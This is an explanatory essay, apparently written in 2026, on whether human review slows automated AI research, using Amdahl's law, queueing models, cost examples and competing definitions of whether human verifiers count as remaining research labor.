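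Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining on its own nine months later, so the argument doesn't rule out every unilateral pause. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Much of the disagreement is about which costs to include in the break-even formula. Suppose a six-week review costs the company $50 million in delay and catches 60% of errors, and each missed error causes a failure that costs the company $100 million. The review pays for itself only if more than 83% of the company's plans contain such an error, so a company that counts only its own losses will skip it. If the same failure would also cost everyone else $10 billion, the review is worthwhile for society when more than about 0.8% of plans contain one.

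A company may therefore have good commercial reasons to reject a review that would benefit the public. If the law required its competitors to wait too, the company would lose less of its lead. Foreign developers not bound by the law could still catch up, which is why Lifland considers an international agreement so important.

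## How much does human review slow an automated loop?

Review that takes up a small part of a project today can take up most of it once AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend five of them checking results. If AI makes everything except the checking 50 times faster, the other 95 days shrink to about two. The project then takes about seven days, including five of review, so it is about 14 times faster. Speeding up the other work even more could never make the project more than 20 times faster, because the checking would still take five days.

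This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for jobs split among many processors. The part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the speed of the whole. Let r be the share of the original time that went on review, s the speedup of everything else, f the fraction of outputs that people still check, and a the factor by which AI speeds up their checking. Then

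speedup = 1 / (r × f / a + (1 − r) / s).

With r at 5% and s at 50, the results are:

| Human review | Speedup | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Every output, at half the old speed | 8 | 10 |
| Every output, at the old speed | 14 | 20 |
| Every output, five times as fast | 34 | 100 |
| A tenth of outputs, at the old speed | 42 | 200 |
| A tenth of outputs, five times as fast | 50 | 1,000 |
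| None | 53 | No limit |

The top row may apply if reviewers need longer to understand work that neither they nor a colleague did. Checking only a tenth of the outputs recovers most of the speed lost to review, and removing people altogether makes the project only about a quarter faster than that.

### What if reviewers can't keep up?

Amdahl's law in this form applies when all work stops until the reviewer has finished. Agents can instead start the next project while a person checks the last one. But someone who used to spend 5% of their time on review can still check at most 20 times as many results, even if they now do nothing else.

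Queues form even before reviewers reach their limit, because results arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. In a standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). For a reviewer who can check 20 results a week, at two hours each:

| Results arriving per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | Half a working day |
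| 18 | Two and a half working days |
| 19 | One week |
| 19.8 | Five weeks |
| 50 | No stable average, as the queue grows by 30 a week |

A company that keeps its reviewers almost fully busy will make its agents wait a long time for review. If the agents produce 50 results a week and a reviewer can check 20, the backlog after a year would be 1,560 results, which would take the reviewer another year and a half to clear.

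Gusev and Bernal Neira have a real backlog of this kind. Within a day, one run of their agent swarms had written more notes than they could read in a week. After a few weeks, they had 45 potential papers and eight proposed programs of experiments. Reviewing these would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months, at three working days each, which they think is probably too low. At $150 an hour, that labor would cost about $190,000. They paid $800 a month for model subscriptions, and estimate that the first four weeks of use would have cost more than $15,000 at ordinary rates.

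Gusev and Bernal Neira's earlier tools had a person check each result before the work moved on, and never produced a meaningful body of results. Their agent swarms, which had no approval steps, produced results within a day. They conclude that their own involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait. But they had also simplified the software and moved to newer models, so removing the approval steps can't account for the whole difference.

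Reviewers can keep up with a growing queue by spending less time on each result. If 200 results arrive each week, the reviewer in the example has 12 minutes for each. Suppose 5% of results are wrong, a two-hour review catches 60% of errors and a 12-minute review catches 15%. The reviewer now catches 1.5 errors a week instead of 0.6, but 8.5 get through instead of 0.4. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that from the outside "a signature looks the same as a review", so managers may not notice the change.

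Some companies release AI work without fully checking it. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* describes an economic model by Christian Catalini of MIT and two colleagues, in which competition pushes companies to do this. Catalini compares the hidden risk to a debt that will eventually come due, and recommends that companies expand automation only as fast as they can trust it.

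The remaining option is to limit production. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, gives an example from arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before publication. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write. The rule spares arXiv's moderators the work of checking these articles but moves that work to journals and conferences. Ma would rather make checking easier by having authors record how each claim depends on its evidence, so that reviewers don't have to work it out from the text.

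Hiring more reviewers also helps, but coordinating them takes time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models teams in which everyone has to keep up with the output of everyone else's agents. In one example, the fastest team for a project has 100 people without AI, and 18 people with agents that increase each person's output tenfold. The 18-person team takes 55% as long as the 100-person team, although the work apart from coordination needs only a tenth of the human effort. Liang chose the coordination overhead for illustration, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

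### How much time does checking take today?

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "human code review has become a new bottleneck" as the company produced more code. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. If engineers had spent 10% of their time on review in 2024, reading eight times as much code at the same speed would take 80% of their time. Anthropic does not report how long changes wait for a reviewer, so we can't tell how much the bottleneck slows the company down.

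The bottleneck also depends partly on company policy. A company can let low-risk changes merge without human approval, as the Claude Code team does.

In the survey of 637 scientists mentioned earlier, from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking the output, which would be over an hour and 45 minutes of a seven-hour saving. Checking takes a quarter or less of the time saved for the other 54%, though 89% of all those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

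In the same survey, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These answers are weaker evidence about review, because the later stages include laboratory experiments and data collection. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that computational fields can complete the whole research cycle digitally, though they may still lack computing power or good data. He expects people to keep validating results in the short and medium term, even if models become very good.

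All these figures are the scientists' own estimates. Hall notes that the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People can also badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR (2026) reports that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. Liang adds that these experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at estimating the benefit.

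Records of scientists' behavior avoid this problem. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. The messages don't record how often the scientists checked an answer by reading it or running the code, so the true share is probably higher.

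### Does human effort have to grow with output?

Liang argues that better agents reduce the amount of human effort per unit of work, but that total effort still grows in proportion to the work as long as some of it is new. In Liang's model, a task consists of E decisions. For a share ν of them, the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. Each decision also requires, on average, some effort to check (v), correct (k) and divide into pieces an agent can handle (d). The total human effort is

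H = (ν + v + k + d) × E.

A task twice as large therefore needs twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the terms in brackets, but human effort keeps growing with task size unless all four fall to zero.

One of Liang's simulations suggests why checking may matter more as models improve. Specifying a decision takes one unit of effort and checking it takes 0.05. If the agent can't infer anything about what the person wants, the person spends 1.05 units per decision. If it infers 99% correctly, the person spends only 0.06 units, 0.05 of them on checking.

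Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth follows from the assumptions, so the simulations illustrate the argument rather than test it. If software can check the output, v no longer has to grow with the task. If agents learn during a task, the share of decisions new to them could keep falling, and human effort might grow much more slowly than the task. Liang also exempts tasks with a fully specified goal that a machine can measure. Karpathy's inner loop is close to such a task, because he wrote one set of instructions whether the agent ran 100 experiments or 700.

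Gusev and Bernal Neira cite Liang's argument, but their experiment fits only part of it. The effort of reviewing the work grew with the output, but the effort of specifying it did not, because they gave the agents a field to work in and no scientific ideas.

Human review doesn't have to grow in proportion to the loop's output if the aim is to estimate the error rate rather than to find every error. The audit sample can be the same size for 100,000 outputs as for 10 million, though at the same error rate the larger loop would let far more wrong results through.

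### Who will be able to check the work?

Catalini and his colleagues argue that automation will also reduce the supply of competent reviewers. People learn to recognize bad work partly by doing simple work, and AI is taking over many of the tasks that companies used to give to junior staff. Catalini calls this the "missing junior loop". Murray reports that the economists cite research that found employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%.

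That figure alone doesn't show that reviewers are becoming scarce. Other economic changes may have contributed to the fall, and some of the affected jobs would never have led to reviewing research. Any shortage would also develop slowly. If careers last 30 years and a profession stops training new people, it loses only about a third of its members in ten years. AI reviewers may improve a great deal in that time, so the loss matters most if people still have to check important work a decade or more from now.

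Experienced people may lose their skills sooner than that if they stop practicing. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code in about five months. Another said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only two comments, but both concern knowledge a reviewer needs when an automated system fails.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) warns that scientists may not develop the judgment to use agents well, and suggests that students do some of their training without them. Students could also train by looking for planted errors in AI output and then seeing the answers. Companies would have to pay for this practice, whereas junior staff used to gain experience while doing useful work.

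### Will computing power run out first?

Human review slows the loop less if something else already limits its speed. Anthropic argues that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly they get results. It expects that if AI systems become able to build their own successors, the pace of AI development will depend entirely on computing power and how efficiently those systems use it.

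The earlier example can include this limit. Suppose part of the original project time goes on waiting for computations that AI can't speed up. Review still takes 5%, and everything else becomes 50 times faster:

| Original time spent waiting for computation | Speedup with review | Speedup without review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 53 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 15 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Removing all human review would make the project only about 10% faster if computation took half of the original time, but more than three times faster if computation took none of it.

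Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment shows that both limits can apply to the same work. Their agents spent most of the time waiting for subscription usage limits to reset, so access to computing limited how fast they produced results. But if each result had needed human approval before the agents could continue, a few weeks of work would have taken more than seven months, and buying more computing would have lengthened the review queue.

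Computing power is therefore more likely to limit large training experiments, while human review is more likely to limit code and theory, which need less computation for each result. An hour-long approval after every five-minute experiment would make Karpathy's inner loop take 13 times as long. A week of review before a three-month training run would make the process only about 8% longer, and a mistake in that run would do far more harm than the delay. The most worthwhile reviews are thus often the ones that slow research least.

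## Do human verifiers count as remaining research labor?

Definitions differ on whether a research loop is fully automated if AI agents do everything except the checking. The practical question is whether the research would suffer if the people who check it left. But forecasts and company rules often depend on the definition used, so two forecasters who expect much the same future can give different dates for automated AI research.

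### Three ways to classify a verifier

On the *task view*, research is a set of tasks, and checking is one of them because deciding whether to keep a result is a step in the research loop. A loop that needs people to check its results is therefore not fully automated, however little time they spend.

By Amdahl's law, even a small remainder of human work can greatly limit how much automation speeds up research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that people work only on the research tasks that AI can't do. If checking is all that people still do, cutting it from 1% of tasks to 0.1% multiplies effective research labor by ten in this model. The model also assumes, as a deliberately cautious choice, that AI's share of tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it.

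The task view fits how scientists work, since a researcher who reruns a suspicious experiment is still doing research. Peer reviewers get less recognition. Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) argue in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* that the research community should publish and credit reviews and hold them to the same standards as other scholarship. But a reviewer can deserve credit without having done part of the research under review.

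On a strict reading of the task view, any human check counts as remaining research labor, even an unnecessary one. If a company added a human approval step to a loop that worked well without it, the loop would no longer count as fully automated.

On the *oversight view*, verifiers resemble auditors or bank examiners. An examiner inspects a bank's loans but does not make them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a clear case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was not doing Anthropic's research, which would presumably have gone on at the same speed without the examination.

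Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also separates the two kinds of work, with one measurement for how much of the research AI performs and another for how well people oversee the agents. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Claude could presumably lead a project whose results people still check.

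The comparison with auditors works less well for people whose verdicts change the research. Auditors are normally not allowed to prepare the accounts they audit, but a reviewer who finds a faulty experiment often fixes it. The oversight view is also easy to abuse, because a company could rename its remaining researchers "overseers" without changing what they do.

On the *counterfactual view*, a verifier counts as research labor only if removing them would make the research slower or worse. This excludes people who only give pointless approvals and includes reviewers who repair experiments, whatever their job title. Taken literally, it also includes the electricians who keep the computers running, so it has to be limited to people who judge the research itself.

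The answer then depends on what would replace the verifier. A person may catch errors that would otherwise get through, but if a $2 AI reviewer would catch the same ones, the research doesn't need that person.

Whether human verifiers count as remaining research labor also depends on how far ahead we look. Liu and colleagues point out that each time a person rejects, revises or endorses an agent's work, the decision is evidence of what good research looks like, and developers could train agents on it. Removing the verifiers might therefore slow the improvement of future agents, even if it left this year's results unchanged.

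### Which of the three jobs is research?

Of the three jobs that reviewers do, finding errors looks most like research. It takes the same skills as doing the experiment and often involves the same actions, such as rerunning code or recalculating a number. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarm of agents, one agent found invalid steps that another agent's checking program had accepted. This was plainly part of the swarm's research, and it would be odd not to call the same work research when a person does it.

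Authorizing looks least like research. A manager who approves the budget for a training run takes responsibility for the consequences, as a hospital director does when allowing a clinical trial to begin, but adds no evidence about whether the method works. A refusal can change the course of the research, but that alone does not make it research labor.

People disagree about whether judging if a result answers the intended question counts as research labor. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and "research taste" as the two skills needed to automate AI research. Research taste includes choosing directions, selecting experiments and interpreting them. Anthropic similarly lists knowing which results to trust as part of research judgment, where it thinks people still have an advantage. By either account, someone who decides that a result on small models is weak evidence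 about large ones is doing research.

Other judgments of fit take no research skill. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) had an AI agent check the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The agent tested the claim both as an exact value and as a rounded one. Two mathematical tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while a third was inconclusive on both. The person making the claim still has to say which reading they meant, but that only requires knowing their own intention.

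Eigner and colleagues conclude that people cannot be removed from the process entirely. They cite a proof by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell whether a formal translation is faithful to the original text. The proof doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it concerns the hardest possible cases, and there is no reason to think people can resolve all of those either. An agent could also ask for the intended reading once, before it starts. In the example, the AI had proposed the claim and a person had only accepted it, so it isn't obvious that there was a human intention to recover.

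### Ten thousand results a week

Suppose agents produce 10,000 results a week, and people review 200 of them and change four. At $200 per review, checking costs $40,000 a week, or $10,000 per change.

| | The four changes are trivial | One change saves a training run | The review exists only because a law requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task view | Counts as research labor | Counts | Counts on a strict reading |
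| Oversight view | Does not count | Finding the error does not count, but repairing it might | Does not count |
| Counterfactual view | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

If the four changes only correct misspelled labels, the research would be just as good without the verifiers. On the task view, they still count as research labor because they do one of the tasks of research. A supporter of that view could add that checking is useful even in a week when it finds no serious errors. The counterfactual view can accommodate this if we judge the verifiers by what we expect them to catch over a long period, rather than by one week's results. The agents might also become more careless if nobody checked their work, although nothing in this case suggests that they would.

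If one of the four errors would have ruined a $100 million training run, catching it pays for 2,500 weeks of review, or about 48 years. On the counterfactual view, the verifiers clearly count as research labor. But if a routine check would have exposed the error after 5% of the budget was spent, the review saved only $5 million. On the oversight view, even a very valuable catch isn't research, just as an examiner who prevents a bank from failing doesn't become a banker. The oversight view is least convincing here as a guide to automation, because a company that removed these verifiers would soon regret it.

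If the law requires human review, a company that dismissed its verifiers would break the law and might have to stop its research, so in that sense it needs them. A fairer test is whether the research would get worse if the law no longer required the review and the company dropped it. If it would not, the loop is fully automated in every technical sense, and the verifiers are there for legal reasons. The law may still have a good purpose, such as protecting the public.

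How the 200 results are chosen matters as much as what the verifiers find. If the choice is random, four changes in 200 suggest that about 200 of the 10,000 results need changing, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 500. In that case the verifiers fix only about one faulty result in 50, and removing them would barely change the overall quality of the results. If an escalation rule instead selects the 200 results on which expensive decisions depend, the same four changes could prevent most of the damage from faulty results.

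### How do published milestones treat verifiers?

Surveys, forecasters and AI companies describe automated research in different words, and a loop whose only humans are verifiers would meet some of their definitions but not others:

| Milestone | Would a loop with only human verifiers qualify? |
|---|---|
| "Unaided" machines outperform people at every task | Only if machines could also check better than people |
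| Machines could take over every occupation | Only if they could also do the verifiers' jobs |
| A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best people alone | Yes, if the agents would still win without their verifiers |
| AI does 99% of research tasks | Yes, if checking makes up no more than 1% of them |
| Models could replace all of a company's researchers | Only if they could replace the verifiers, or verifiers are not researchers |
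| AI progress doubles in speed | Yes, if progress is fast enough |
| A company has an automated AI researcher | Probably |
| AI systems build their own successors | Yes |

The first two wordings come from a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites. The median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job. The wording therefore probably explains much of the 69-year gap. Both questions are about what machines could do rather than what companies let them do, so machines could meet either definition while people kept checking their work out of habit. The survey is now too old for its dates to be very useful.

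The AI Futures Project's milestones come closer to a counterfactual test. Its *Automated Coder* was originally an AI that could replace all of a company's human coders and work as fast as those coders would without AI. In August 2026, the project described it as the point where the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

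These definitions compare agents alone with people alone, but a company with verifiers needs to compare agents alone with agents and verifiers together. Suppose the best human team would produce 100 useful results a year, agents alone would produce 400, and agents with verifiers would produce 600. The company has passed the milestone, although the verifiers still raise its output by half. If the agents' mistakes would limit them to 80 results without verifiers, the company has not passed the milestone, even if its people only check the agents' work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses a similar standard: AI must advance the field "without human help" at least about as fast as human labor would.

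One way to meet the threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy is for its models to be able to replace all its researchers, but it is unclear whether verifiers count as researchers. Needing supervision can't by itself disqualify a model from replacing junior staff, since people check junior staff's work too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The 16 may have had different ideas of how much checking was acceptable.

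The other way is for AI progress to double in speed, whatever the remaining people do. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but that the models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's staff were still choosing research directions then, so a model can reach such a threshold well before verifiers are the only people left.

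OpenAI's goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote* quotes a more cautious statement, in which the company believes it may have automated a significant fraction by then. A loop with human verifiers would probably satisfy either version, since human researchers still count as researchers when colleagues and referees check their work.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His prediction leaves out human verifiers, so it could come true even if people inspected every stage of that training.

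Anthropic's scenarios place judging results under partial automation and verifying them under full automation, although the distinction between the two can be thin. In one scenario that Anthropic described in June 2026, AI development is "substantially automated" but people set research directions and "judge results". In the next, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors and people move most of their effort to "oversight, validation, and verification".

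The practical difference between the two scenarios is probably whether the research loop has to wait for human verifiers. Anthropic expects computing power to set the pace in the second scenario, which is possible only if the verifiers work quickly enough or inspect results without holding up the next experiment. If the loop stopped for their approval, it would fit the first scenario better, even if they did the same checking.

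### How could a company measure verification labor?

Hours are the most obvious measure. If each of the 200 reviews takes an hour, they need five full-time people. Those five might be the only people still involved. All the remaining human labor would then be verification, but that is a poor measure of how automated the research is. It helps to compare their time with the time people would have needed to do all the work themselves. At 20 hours per result, 10,000 results would take 200,000 hours, and the 200 hours of checking are 0.1% of that.

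Reviewers' hours are hard to record when they supervise several agents at once. In a trial of AI coding tools, METR (2026) judged its measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who worked this way. A person who glances at five agents in ten minutes hasn't spent a measurable amount of time on any one of them. A company could instead get a fair estimate of total review time by asking reviewers at random moments what they are doing.

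The share of outputs that reviewers change is easier to get because it is already in the system's logs. In the example, it is 2% of the results that people read and 0.04% of all results. But this measure gives a misspelled label the same weight as an error that would ruin a training run, and it makes a reviewer who changes things needlessly look more useful than one who leaves good work alone. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. That probably reflects better models, but the rate would also fall if people paid less attention.

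Loss avoided fits the counterfactual view best. It is the harm that verifiers prevent, minus the cost of their false alarms and delays. It is hard to measure because a few rare events can account for nearly all of it. Suppose the verifiers save a $100 million training run once every 500 weeks on average. They are worth $200,000 a week, five times what they cost. But there is a 90% chance that any given year will pass without such a save, and that year's record would look the same as if the verifiers were useless.

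When work is inexpensive and reversible, a company can measure directly what it loses without human review by leaving a random half of the outputs unreviewed and comparing how the two halves turn out. Frontier training runs are too few and too expensive for this, so the company has to estimate what each known error would have cost, and the people making that estimate may be the reviewers whose jobs depend on it.

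#### A record in every paper

Eigner and colleagues propose that each AI-assisted paper come with a record of who decided what. People would make decisions at four fixed points. Before the work begins, they state the claims and what would count as success. After the automated tools have run, they review how the agent interpreted any ambiguous claims. After an audit, they decide what to do about each mismatch between a claim and what the tools checked. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts.

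A "dialog report" then reconstructs the collaboration from the transcript. It counts the times a person's correction changed the AI's next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for success, and the times the AI corrected the person in the same way. For each turning point, it quotes the decisive words and lists the human and AI contributions side by side.

The report deliberately gives no overall human or AI share. Eigner and colleagues argue that a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and a final approval have no common unit, and they warn that the counts "do not measure authorship". This limit is sensible, but it means the record alone can't show what fraction of the checking people did. They also haven't yet tested the record on their own worked example, for which they ran only the automated tools.

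Keeping such a record need not take much work. Liu and colleagues designed a background program that extracts research decisions from conversations between people and agents. It labels each decision by its origin, for example whether it came from the user, or whether the AI suggested it or carried it out.

Both methods depend on what people say to the agent, so they can miss careful reading that leads to no change. In the 10,000-result case, the record would show four corrections whether the reviewer studied the other 196 results closely or approved them without looking. A record of checking should therefore also include how many results people opened and roughly how long they spent on them.
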